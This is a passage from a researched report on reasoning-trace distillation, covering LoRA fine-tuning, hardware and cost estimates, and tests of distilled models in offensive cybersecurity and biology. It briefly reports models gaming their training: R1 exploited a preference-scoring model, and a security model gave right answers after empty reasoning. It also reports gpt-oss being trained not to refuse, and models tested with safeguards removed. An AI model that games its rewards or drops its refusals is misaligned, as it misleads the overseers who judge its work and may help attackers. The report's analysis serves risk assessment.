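Over repeated rounds, traces with a given error come to dominate the set if they pass the filter more often than sound traces do, and disappear if they pass less often. In the example, the ratio of shortcuts to sound traces grows by a factor of 1/0.8 each round, a 25% increase.

This also explains why wrong traces do so little harm in a seed. Llama's seed of wrong solutions came before reinforcement learning with a perfect checker, which could remove the errors later. No later stage removes errors that the checker itself accepts. DeepSeek-AI saw this when it used a model to score R1's answers by human preference. Longer training with those scores led R1 to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses, so the company used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

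In most laboratory biology, the only conclusive way to check a proposal is to do the experiment. Even a laboratory that could test a thousand proposals a day would need more than 14 years to test 5.3 million, the number of attempts R1-Zero made. Software predictions can replace some experiments, as they did for reactions in ether0's training, but the loop will then also reward proposals that exploit the software's errors. A stronger teacher model can judge the student's attempts instead, but this requires continued requests to the teacher, and it can't detect mistakes outside its own knowledge.

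### When a seed replaces teacher traces

If the student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it needs on average 1/p attempts to produce one correct trace, which is about three at p = 0.3 and a thousand at p = 0.001. A seed that raises p from 0.001 to 0.3 therefore reduces the attempts needed by a factor of about 300, and the student can then write most of the training set itself. This favorable case requires a student that already has the necessary knowledge, a checker that is hard to fool and a good supply of questions. Competition mathematics and much of programming meet all three conditions.

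When p is close to zero because the student lacks a fact, the loop has almost no correct traces to select. An answer key can supply some of the missing facts, as each hint in STaR gave the model one correct answer, but it covers only the questions in the key. The other facts have to come from a teacher's traces or other text, so starting with a small seed saves few traces. Even when the student has the knowledge, a single round of training on its own correct answers may achieve little, as Kim and colleagues found with a small Qwen model.

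## Distillation by parameter-efficient fine-tuning on cheap hardware

Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter of a student, takes far more memory than running the same model. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction and running averages that steady the corrections. A 32-billion-parameter student therefore needs over 500 GB, more than any single graphics card has, even before it processes any traces. Parameter-efficient methods avoid most of this memory use by freezing the original model and training a small addition to it.

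### How LoRA works

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, grids of parameters that multiply the numbers passing through each layer. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

W is a d_out × d_in matrix, B is d_out × r, and A is r × d_in, where r is the rank. The scaling constant α is fixed. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged student. A and B form an adapter with r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters.

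One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 16.8 million parameters. Its rank-16 adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of the method by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adapters for the whole model have about 3 million parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256.

LoRA saves less computing time than memory, because the frozen matrices are still used in every calculation. For a matrix with N rows and columns, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token and LoRA of rank r takes 2N² + 6Nr, a little over two-thirds as many. This saving may not appear in practice, as *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), a study of teaching models about recent events, found no measurable speed-up.

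Quantized versions save more memory by storing the frozen weights less precisely. The best known, *QLoRA* (2023), uses 4 bits per weight instead of 16. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the method divides the weights into blocks and gives each block its own scale. As *Resource-Efficient & Effective Code Summarization* (2025) explains, it also compresses the scales and moves some training data to the computer's ordinary memory when the card runs short. The adapter itself stays at higher precision. In *FinLoRA* (2024), a project on financial text, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 30.9 GB with 16-bit weights, 11.4 GB with 8-bit weights and 8.3 GB with 4-bit weights. QLoRA matched 16-bit training in its developers' tests, but the comparison with full fine-tuning covered only models of up to 3 billion parameters on conventional language tasks, so it is weak evidence about long reasoning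 traces.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning on long traces

Li, Cao and colleagues, who also ran the scrambled-trace experiments, used both methods to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. The LoRA runs used rank 64. Scores are percentages.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 48.9 |
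| 7,000 traces, full | 87.8 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| 7,000 traces, LoRA | 86.6 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 17,000 traces, full | 87.8 | 33.3 | 70.0 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| 17,000 traces, LoRA | 86.6 | 33.3 | 90.0 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Teacher | 90.4 | 33.3 | 75.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 |

The paper describes LoRA as similar or even superior to full fine-tuning. "Similar" is fair, but the evidence for "superior" is weak. On the three larger tests, LoRA trails by 0.1 to 1.7 points at both data sizes, and its apparent wins amount to two AIME problems and eight of the 40 AMC problems. Its AMC score is 15 points above the teacher's, which is probably luck. The teacher was also weak enough that both methods nearly matched it, which left little room for either to pull ahead. The paper's headline score of 56.7% on AIME 2024 comes from full fine-tuning on R1's traces, not from LoRA.

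Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more systematically. The company trained Llama and Qwen3 models for one pass over a general instruction set and part of OpenThoughts3, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each correction) in every case. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at equal rates would put one at a disadvantage. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Low-rank LoRA followed these curves for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

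According to Thinking Machines, LoRA matches full fine-tuning when its adapters cover all layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and have enough parameters to hold what the data teaches. Large batches (many examples per weight update) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. The company's supervised experiments measured how well the models predicted text, so they don't directly show that the two methods score equally on mathematics tests.

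The second condition allows a rough estimate of how many traces an adapter can take. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that adapters store at least 2 bits per trainable parameter. Thinking Machines estimates that memorizing text takes at most about 1 bit per token. An adapter with P parameters could then memorize

$$n \approx \frac{2P}{T}$$

traces of T tokens each. A rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, enough for 17,000 traces of s1's average length. DeepSeek-AI's 4.3 billion tokens would need more than 2 billion trainable parameters. These figures are cautious, because a student can learn to reason without memorizing its traces word for word.

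Results on larger datasets fit this estimate. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 prompts gave 60% on AIME 2024, and rank-32 LoRA trailed by 13%. That adapter has roughly 90 million parameters, far fewer than the formula requires, but the company also used large batches, so capacity may not explain the whole gap. A further round of on-policy distillation reduced the gap to 6%. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), LoRA recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, and raising the rank from 64 to 128 generally narrowed the gap.

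### How small an adapter can be

A tiny adapter should be enough to learn from a thousand traces. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) tested the smallest possible rank by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the s1.1 set with a rank-1 adapter that had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

| Test | Untrained | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
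|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The methods differ by three problems on AIME. This strongly supports the elicitation hypothesis, since 8 million added parameters can hardly hold a whole new body of mathematical knowledge. A smaller student may need a larger adapter. *HyperAdapt* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on s1's thousand traces, rank-1 LoRA did substantially worse than the paper's own method with the same number of trainable parameters.

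Two better-known results on tiny adapters used reinforcement learning instead of a teacher's traces. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter student and trained LoRA adapters on two data-center GPUs. The best model raised the student's average over six tests from 41.2% to 50.6%, and its AIME 2024 score from 23.3% to 43.3%. Adapters of rank 4 to 64 all gave similar averages. The team chose the best of several saved versions by their scores on the same tests, which inflates the reported results. They suggest that LoRA quickly teaches the student a format for reasoning while preserving what it knows. That is plausible for this student, but *Tina* doesn't show that an adapter can replace the student's earlier distillation.

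*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Its method combines fixed random matrices and trains only the weights given to each, sharing those weights across layers. With 13 trainable parameters, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on the school problems in GSM8K. Part of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, because the paper also reports that the untrained model scored 88.2% under another test setup. The result on a harder mix of six mathematics tests is more convincing. Training 196 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% for full training.

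Supervised fine-tuning did far worse at these sizes, reaching 84% on GSM8K with 120 parameters, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning's performance. Morris and colleagues explain that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, while supervised training pushes the student to copy every token, relevant or not. Trace distillation therefore needs a larger adapter than the reinforcement learning results suggest. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

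### Whether an adapter can hold new facts

If adapters mainly change how a student reasons, they should do worse than full fine-tuning when the student has to learn many new facts. The usual evidence is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which LoRA did substantially worse than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, both with about 100,000 instruction examples and with 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining (further training on ordinary text). Full fine-tuning's weight changes had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter's. But programming and mathematics involve skills as well as facts, so the study doesn't isolate factual learning.

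*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* comes closer to a direct test. It trained Llama-3.2-3B on recent text, then asked the model about events after its original training data ended. Before this training, the model scored 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, and full training raised this to 0.540. LoRA achieved 73% of that gain at rank 128 (0.525) and 89% at rank 256 (0.534).

Those shares nearly match the ones Ward and colleagues obtained for reasoning at rank 1. The students and datasets were too different to compare exactly, but the pattern supports a weaker form of the prediction, which is that LoRA can teach facts but seems to need a much higher rank for them than for a way of reasoning. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) likewise found that an adapter's capacity for new facts is finite and grows with its rank.

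The adapter's capacity is unlikely to limit what the model learns from a small set of traces. At 2 bits per parameter, the 40-million-parameter adapter could store 80 million bits. Assuming for illustration that a fact takes 100 bits, that is 800,000 facts, far more than a thousand traces could supply. LoRA may also help protect existing knowledge, since the 2024 study found that it caused less forgetting outside the training subject.

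Thinking Machines got worse results from attention-only adapters, even with equal numbers of parameters, and Ward and colleagues' student did very badly once they removed its feed-forward adapters. These results complicate the division between style and facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the attention layers taught a model how to do a task but almost no new facts, so attention-only adapters should be enough if traces teach only a way of working. Feed-forward layers probably do more than store facts, but traces may also teach more than when to use existing steps.

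### What fits on one card

In 2026, high-end consumer cards have 24 or 32 GB of memory. Data-center cards with 80 GB remain common, and newer ones have 141 GB or more. The frozen weights take 2 bytes per parameter at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

Long traces add to this because training must keep intermediate results for every token until it has calculated the corrections. A common technique, checkpointing, keeps one list of d numbers per layer and recalculates the rest. At 2 bytes per number, a trace of T tokens in a model with L layers then takes

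$$M \approx 2 \times T \times L \times d \text{ bytes}$$

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 64 layers and d = 5,120, so a trace of 4,700 tokens takes about 3 GB and one of 30,000 tokens about 20 GB. The table applies the same formula to other typical students.

| Student | Weights, 4-bit | Weights, 16-bit | Added by 4,700 tokens | Added by 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4 GB | 16 GB | 1 GB | 8 GB |
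| 14B | 7 GB | 30 GB | 2 GB | 15 GB |
| 32B | 16 GB | 66 GB | 3 GB | 20 GB |
| 70B | 35 GB | 141 GB | 6 GB | 39 GB |

These are minimums, because the adapter, the quantization scales and the calculation of token probabilities can add several gigabytes. With 4-bit weights, a consumer card can comfortably train students of 8 billion parameters, or 14 billion if the traces are not too long. A 32-billion-parameter student barely fits. QLoRA trained a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card, but it relied on moving data to ordinary memory for long examples, which were rare in its data but are normal in reasoning traces.

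An 80 GB card can hold a 32-billion-parameter student in 4-bit form along with long traces, or a 70-billion-parameter one with shorter traces. FinLoRA measured 42.8 GB for a 70-billion-parameter Llama on its financial texts. All of a model's parameters must be in memory, even if it uses only some of them for each token. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about 18 GB in 4-bit form, although it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. Reinforcement learning leaves less room for long traces because the card must also generate text. The guide gives maximum lengths of 6,100 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter LoRA run and 47,500 for an 8-billion-parameter QLoRA run, both with memory savings applied.

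Cutting traces short saves memory, but it badly hurt s1's student. A smaller student avoids this problem but learns less from a small set of traces. The limited memory of a consumer card is therefore a real handicap, but renting a single data-center card removes it. Ward and colleagues trained their rank-1 adapter on eight H200 cards with over 1,100 GB of memory in total, so a tiny adapter doesn't by itself show that training was cheap.

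## What harvesting traces and training a student cost

The final training run is usually a small part of the cost of making a reasoning model. Traces from most commercial teachers cost far more. News stories in early 2025 put the price of a reasoning model at under $50, which was about right for the final training run alone.

### The cost formula

The cost of a distillation project, in dollars, is

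$$C = \frac{N \times T \times p}{10^6} + G \times h + E$$

N is the number of traces collected (not the number used for training), T is the average number of tokens in each, and p is the teacher's price per million output tokens. G is the number of GPU-hours (one graphics card running for one hour), and h is the hourly rent per GPU. E is the cost of everything else, including selection, checking, failed runs and evaluation.

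If a mathematics trace has 10,000 tokens and the teacher model costs $20 per million tokens, each trace costs 20 cents. At that rate, 1,000 traces cost $200 and 800,000 cost $160,000.

Measured traces are shorter, averaging 4,700 tokens in s1's 1,000 selected traces, 3,600 in the pool of 59,029 and 5,355 in DeepSeek-AI's training set. Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1's geometry traces average about 5,100 tokens and its biology traces about 2,900, so a biology trace costs little more than half as much.

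Token prices vary much more than trace lengths. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* lists $25 per million output tokens for that model, including thinking tokens. Gizmodo gives $30 for GPT-5.5, and the cost-management company Finout lists $15 for GPT-5.5 in batch mode and $50 for Claude Fable 5. TechNode reports a list price of $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The table applies these prices to the measured lengths.

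| Teacher and price per million tokens | 1,000 traces (s1's selected set) | 59,029 traces (s1's harvest) | 804,745 examples (DeepSeek-AI's set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.87 | $4 | $185 | $3,750 |
| GPT-5.5 in batches, $15 | $71 | $3,190 | $64,600 |
| Claude Opus 5, $25 | $118 | $5,310 | $108,000 |
| GPT-5.5, $30 | $141 | $6,380 | $129,000 |
| Claude Fable 5, $50 | $235 | $10,600 | $215,000 |

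These figures assume that each teacher would write as much as the original one did, but according to eesel AI, a model's effort setting affects the bill more than the choice of model. The s1 lengths also leave out the final answers, which add a little. At $5 per million input tokens, 59,029 questions of 200 tokens each would add only $59.

Running the teacher privately can be cheaper than paying list prices. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at $2 an hour. That is just over a cent per example, or about $2.30 per million tokens kept, including the cost of generating the wrong answers that DeepSeek-AI discarded.

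### Training on 1,000 traces and on 59,000

s1's training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 cards, or about 7 GPU-hours. Training the same student on all 59,000 traces took 394.

Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide published by the cloud marketplace Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12 per H100-hour and cites a market median of $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's reserved blocks at $5.97.

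| Price per H100-hour | 7 hours (1,000 traces) | 394 hours (59,000 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (low end) | $14 | $788 |
| $3.39 (median) | $24 | $1,340 |
| $5.97 (Amazon, reserved) | $42 | $2,350 |
| $12.29 (high end) | $86 | $4,840 |

A small customer may pay more than this for a short run. Renting sixteen cards for a full hour at Amazon's rate costs $96, even if training ends after 26 minutes. Training a LoRA adapter instead would need fewer cards.

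At the median rental price, training for five passes, as in s1, costs a little over two cents per trace. Collecting a 3,600-token trace costs the same when the teacher model's price is about $6.40 per million tokens. Above that price, collecting traces costs more than training on them.

The choice of teacher changes the share of the total cost that careful selection saves. With Opus 5, collecting 59,029 traces and training on all of them would cost about $6,650. Training on only the best thousand would cut this to about $5,340, a saving of 20%. With V4 Pro, the total would fall from about $1,520 to $210, a saving of about 86%. The reduced totals don't include the cost of selecting the traces.

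### Rising rents and falling token prices

Graphics cards normally become cheaper to rent as they age, but in 2026 rental prices rose. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Silicon Data: an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise and attributes it to surging demand for Claude and for open models. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

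Two reports based on another index, from Ornn Data, give different figures for the rise. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% for the H100 since January, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%. The larger figure may instead measure how far rents exceed what they would be if cards lost value steadily over six years. Asianet Newsable gives a range of 9% to 143% for that gap, exactly the range the second report gives for increases across all the cards it covers.

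Token prices, by contrast, have fallen. Finout lists Fable 5's output at a third of the price of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread stored input on Opus 5.5, which it says is 5% of the normal input price. The normal price must therefore be $4, compared with $5 for Opus 5. If Opus 5.5 output still costs five times as much as input, as on several other Anthropic models, its output costs $20 per million tokens, the price assumed in the first example.

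For small training sets, the choice of teacher affects cost far more than the rise in rents does. Even the 54% increase would add less than $10 to the cost of training s1, while switching from Fable 5 to V4 Pro would cut the cost of the harvest by more than $10,000. But the cheaper model may be a worse teacher, and the controlled experiments showed how much that can matter.

### What the "$50 reasoning model" left out

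The $50 figure spread through coverage of s1 in February 2025, including SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025) and Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50*. The Gizmodo article specified that the $50 was in cloud computing credits. Seven GPU-hours cost less than $50 if a GPU rents for less than about $7.10 an hour, so the claim is plausible for the final training run.

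It leaves out most of the project. For the difficulty filter, Claude graded two Qwen models' attempts at about 51,600 questions. If Claude read 1,500 tokens and wrote 200 for each attempt, grading would cost about $770 at the current price of a mid-range Claude model. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained comparison models, including one on the full pool and one on traces from Claude 3.7, which worked less well than R1's. The table shows estimated costs for the main items today, using Opus 5 as the teacher and the median rent.

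| Item | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the pool | 59,029 traces | $5,310 |
| Grading for the difficulty filter | 103,000 judgments | $770 |
| Training s1 | 7 GPU-hours | $24 |
| Training on the full pool, for comparison | 394 GPU-hours | $1,340 |
| About seven other runs on 1,000 traces | 49 GPU-hours | $170 |
| Total | | $7,610 |

The run behind the headline accounts for 0.3% of this total. With V4 Pro as the teacher, the total would be about $2,500. Neither total includes salaries, running the Qwen models or testing the results. Testing s1 with 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem would generate about 13 million tokens, nearly three times as many as the training set contains.

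The largest omission is the student's pretraining. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, that is 133,000 GPU-hours, or $450,000 at the median rent. Muennighoff and colleagues say that pretraining spans trillions of tokens, so the student probably cost millions of dollars to build. The same method gives three GPU-hours for s1's fine-tuning, which took seven, so the pretraining estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Gizmodo makes a similar point about the teacher, saying that s1 "piggybacked off all the training of Gemini".

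The headlines about R1 also left out the cost of pretraining its base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says that the company made the model for $300,000. *DeepSeek-R1* lists $294,000: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1 itself. All of this work began from a base model that DeepSeek-AI had already pretrained.

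Because of these omissions, the $50 claim badly understates what it takes to create a reasoning model from nothing, but it is close to the truth for someone copying s1. That person doesn't have to pay for pretraining, because the student is free to download. The team has also published its thousand questions, so new traces from V4 Pro and a training run at the median rent would cost about $28.

### Knowledge, checking and access

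Once a thousand traces cost less than a laptop, money is rarely what stops a project. The formula shows where the difficulty goes. If the teacher answers correctly with probability a, and the project keeps only correct traces, each one costs

$$\text{cost per correct trace} = \frac{T \times p}{10^6 \times a}$$

A trace of s1's average length costs about 12 cents at Opus 5's price. At a 1% success rate, which R1 failed to reach on many of ether0's chemistry tasks, each correct trace would cost $11.75, and a thousand would cost nearly $12,000. That is still affordable. But if the teacher lacks the knowledge altogether, the success rate is close to zero and a larger budget doesn't help.

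Checking traces can cost far more than generating them. In the s1 estimate, Claude's judgments cost less than a cent each because it had reference answers to compare against. If each check instead required a $100 laboratory test, finding a thousand correct answers at a 1% success rate would take 100,000 tests and cost $10 million. A project could skip the checks, as s1 partly did, but then someone teaching a student new procedures couldn't know whether the traces were right.

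Access to the teacher can also be an obstacle. According to Finout, Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable 5 that look for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. It sends matching requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, and charges that model's lower price. A customer willing to pay Fable 5's list price may therefore not get its traces in the subjects where misuse matters most. Some companies also charge for the whole trace but show the customer only a summary. Even in mathematics, the s1 team lost about 8% of its questions to errors from Google's service.

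An open-weight teacher removes the access problem, but not the other two.

### Whether low cost by itself widens the pool

Gizmodo mentions that some people in AI safety fear that letting anyone modify models will lead to abuse such as spam and deepfakes. Low cost is probably enough to enable such abuse, even without special knowledge, because models already have the skill and a person can judge the result at a glance.

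The argument extends to harder skills in two ways. First, cheap runs allow trial and error, which can make up for some lack of expertise. At $24 per run, $10,000 pays for more than 400 training runs on a thousand traces each. Second, only one group has to do the expensive part. If it publishes its selected traces, others can train on them for the price of a single run, and if it publishes the finished student, they can download it for free. How many people can build such a model then matters less than whether any of them releases it.

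Both points depend on being able to tell a good result from a bad one. Four hundred runs are of little use without a test that measures the intended skill, and a published model may not do what its makers claim. The argument is strong in programming, where running the code gives quick feedback, but weaker in laboratory work, where each trial is slow and so expensive that the saving on traces is small by comparison.

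The number of people a price cut adds also depends on the starting price. Suppose 100 people have the skill and motive to misuse a model, and 5 of them could spend $300,000 while 90 could spend $5,000. Cutting the cost from $300,000 to $5,000 adds 85 people, and cutting it further to $30 adds at most 10. By this reasoning, moving from reinforcement learning on R1's scale to copying a finished model widened the pool most. Reducing the training set from tens of thousands of traces to one thousand probably mattered much less.

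## Direct tests in cybersecurity and hazardous biology

Researchers have published many learning curves for mathematics and several for medicine, but few direct tests in offensive cybersecurity or hazardous biology. In August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous someone could make its open-weight model gpt-oss by training it further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that they had little earlier work on such releases to draw on. Companies that run these tests also withhold details that might help an attacker, often including the number of traces.

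### Exact traces or what users normally see

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes a study of how much a student's cyber skill benefits from the full traces OpenAI hides from users. The company trained copies of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work on coding and defensive security tasks. One version learned from the teacher's exact traces, and the other from what users normally see, namely final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's exchanges with software tools.

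OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student trained on the exact traces usually did better after supervised fine-tuning. After OpenAI trained both students further, the exact-trace student led only at the highest level of computation tested and lost at lower levels. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the further training was reinforcement learning and that the computation was the inference budget, the amount a model may use while working on a task. It mentions the exact-trace student's lead at higher budgets but not its loss at lower ones.

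The reversal may come from the length of the traces. A student model trained on full traces tends to write long ones itself, so with a small budget it may run out of tokens before it finishes, as several student models in mathematics did. Neither news report gives response lengths, so this is only a guess.

Both students learned from the teacher, so the comparison shows what exact traces add to the visible output, not the total cyber skill that distillation transfers. Training on the visible output alone may help considerably, as training on written answers without traces did in the HuatuoGPT-o1 experiments.

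OpenAI concludes that protecting its traces may limit the transfer of offensive cyber skill. The results only partly support this, because hiding the traces gave no protection at the smaller budgets once both students had gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide them. Its wider concern is more persuasive, because the training tasks were ordinary programming and defense, but the ability to find a flaw in a program is equally useful to an attacker.

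Neither news report gives the number of traces, the size of the student model or any scores, and neither mentions a comparison between larger and smaller training sets. The published results therefore don't show whether the student needed a thousand traces or a million.

### When a stronger model's solutions did not help

In a side experiment, Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two gpt-oss models. They fine-tuned it on successful solutions to capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text. The solutions came from an early version of o3, a stronger OpenAI model. The fine-tuning did not improve gpt-oss's score, even when gpt-oss first rewrote the solutions in its own words.

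The solutions came from part of a training collection of only 264 challenges. One challenge can yield many different solutions, so the small number of challenges limits the variety of the traces but not how many there can be.

A small training set is probably not the main reason for the failure. Gpt-oss had already been trained to reason with extensive reinforcement learning, so it had less to gain than an ordinary chat model. In mathematics, R1's traces likewise lowered the scores of a Qwen student that already reasoned well. Wallace and colleagues also found that most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged how long its tools would take, abandoned promising approaches and guessed when it should have continued. The result is weak evidence about a student that starts without such training, such as the pretrained one in OpenAI's later study.

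Reinforcement learning, their main method, did only slightly better. It appeared to raise the score on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss remained below o3. They also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where a model has to explore and carry out a sequence of steps. All the models, including o3, scored zero on these unless given hints.

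Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from their results to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on a private computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

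### Security knowledge and multi-step operations

Developers of defensive models publish more about their data. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which Cisco built to help security staff analyze threats. Cisco first continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on 8 billion tokens of security text. It then fine-tuned the model on about two million examples with reasoning traces, generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and finished with reinforcement learning. More than a quarter of the examples, and so at least half a million, concern security.

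On 2,500 multiple-choice questions about attackers and their methods, the model scored 69.1%. An earlier Cisco chat model built on the same security-trained base scored 65.0%, and a general-purpose Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 69.2%. With so many questions, the four-point gain over the earlier Cisco model is unlikely to be luck, but it is small for two million examples. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.2, about as much as some of the medical projects achieved with 20,000 to 33,000 traces.

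This gap does not isolate the effect of the traces. The chat model had already been fine-tuned, unlike an untrained student, and part of the newer model's lead may come from reinforcement learning. Both models had the extra pretraining, so it cannot explain the gap, though it may have supplied much of the knowledge that the newer model learned to use from the traces.

Yang and colleagues also tested models from Primus, a project that provides security datasets and a chat model trained on data distilled from larger models. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning beat every other model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, including those from Primus, on eight of ten security tests.

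Scores on such tests can rise without much reasoning. During reinforcement learning, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning learned to give correct answers after empty or meaningless traces, and the team had to add a penalty to stop this. The finished model scored 84.8% on a test of general security knowledge but 41.1% on 200 questions that require several linked deductions.

Even those questions end with a single choice. In a real operation, each action changes what the attacker can do next, and a mistake may block the remaining steps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a more realistic test, which the UK and US government AI institutes ran in July 2026. It simulates a 32-step attack across about 20 machines on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes also measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws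 in a browser component. In these tests, the leading US models ran without their usual safeguards. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are large Chinese open-weight models.

| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to the highest level | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average network steps reached, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

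Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest publicly available closed model succeeded six or seven times in ten. If every step were equally hard and a model could not recover from a failure, its overall chance of success would be the product of its chances at each step, as in a long mathematics solution. An overall success rate of 10% would then mean about 93% per step, and 65% would mean almost 99%. A difference of about six percentage points per step, which would look modest on a knowledge test, would therefore be enough to explain the gap between the two models.

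This calculation is approximate. It predicts that Kimi K3 would complete 12 steps on average, but the model reached 17, so the steps must differ in difficulty or the model must sometimes recover from mistakes. One success in ten attempts also gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. Still, the calculation shows why a four-point gain on multiple-choice questions is poor evidence about whether a model can carry out an attack. The simulation is easier than many real targets because nobody defends the network.

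The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails the US models. The scores can't confirm this because they don't show how much of any model's skill came from copying. Both Chinese models are far larger than the students in most trace experiments, so a small student would probably do even worse on the long attack.

The comparison with o3 is already dated. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had completed another simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run cost $168 in tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time, and the UK institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. Again, the tested models lacked the safeguards of the public versions. The 2025 result, in which a gpt-oss student learned nothing from an early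 version of o3, is therefore weak evidence about what a student could learn from the best current teacher, if the student's owner could collect that teacher's traces at all.

### How far OpenAI could push gpt-oss in biology

The most thorough public test in biology is another part of the gpt-oss study. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning rather than trace distillation, gave the model web browsing, and trained it not to refuse. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. The result is therefore closer to a worst-case estimate than to an estimate of what a small group could do with a thousand traces.

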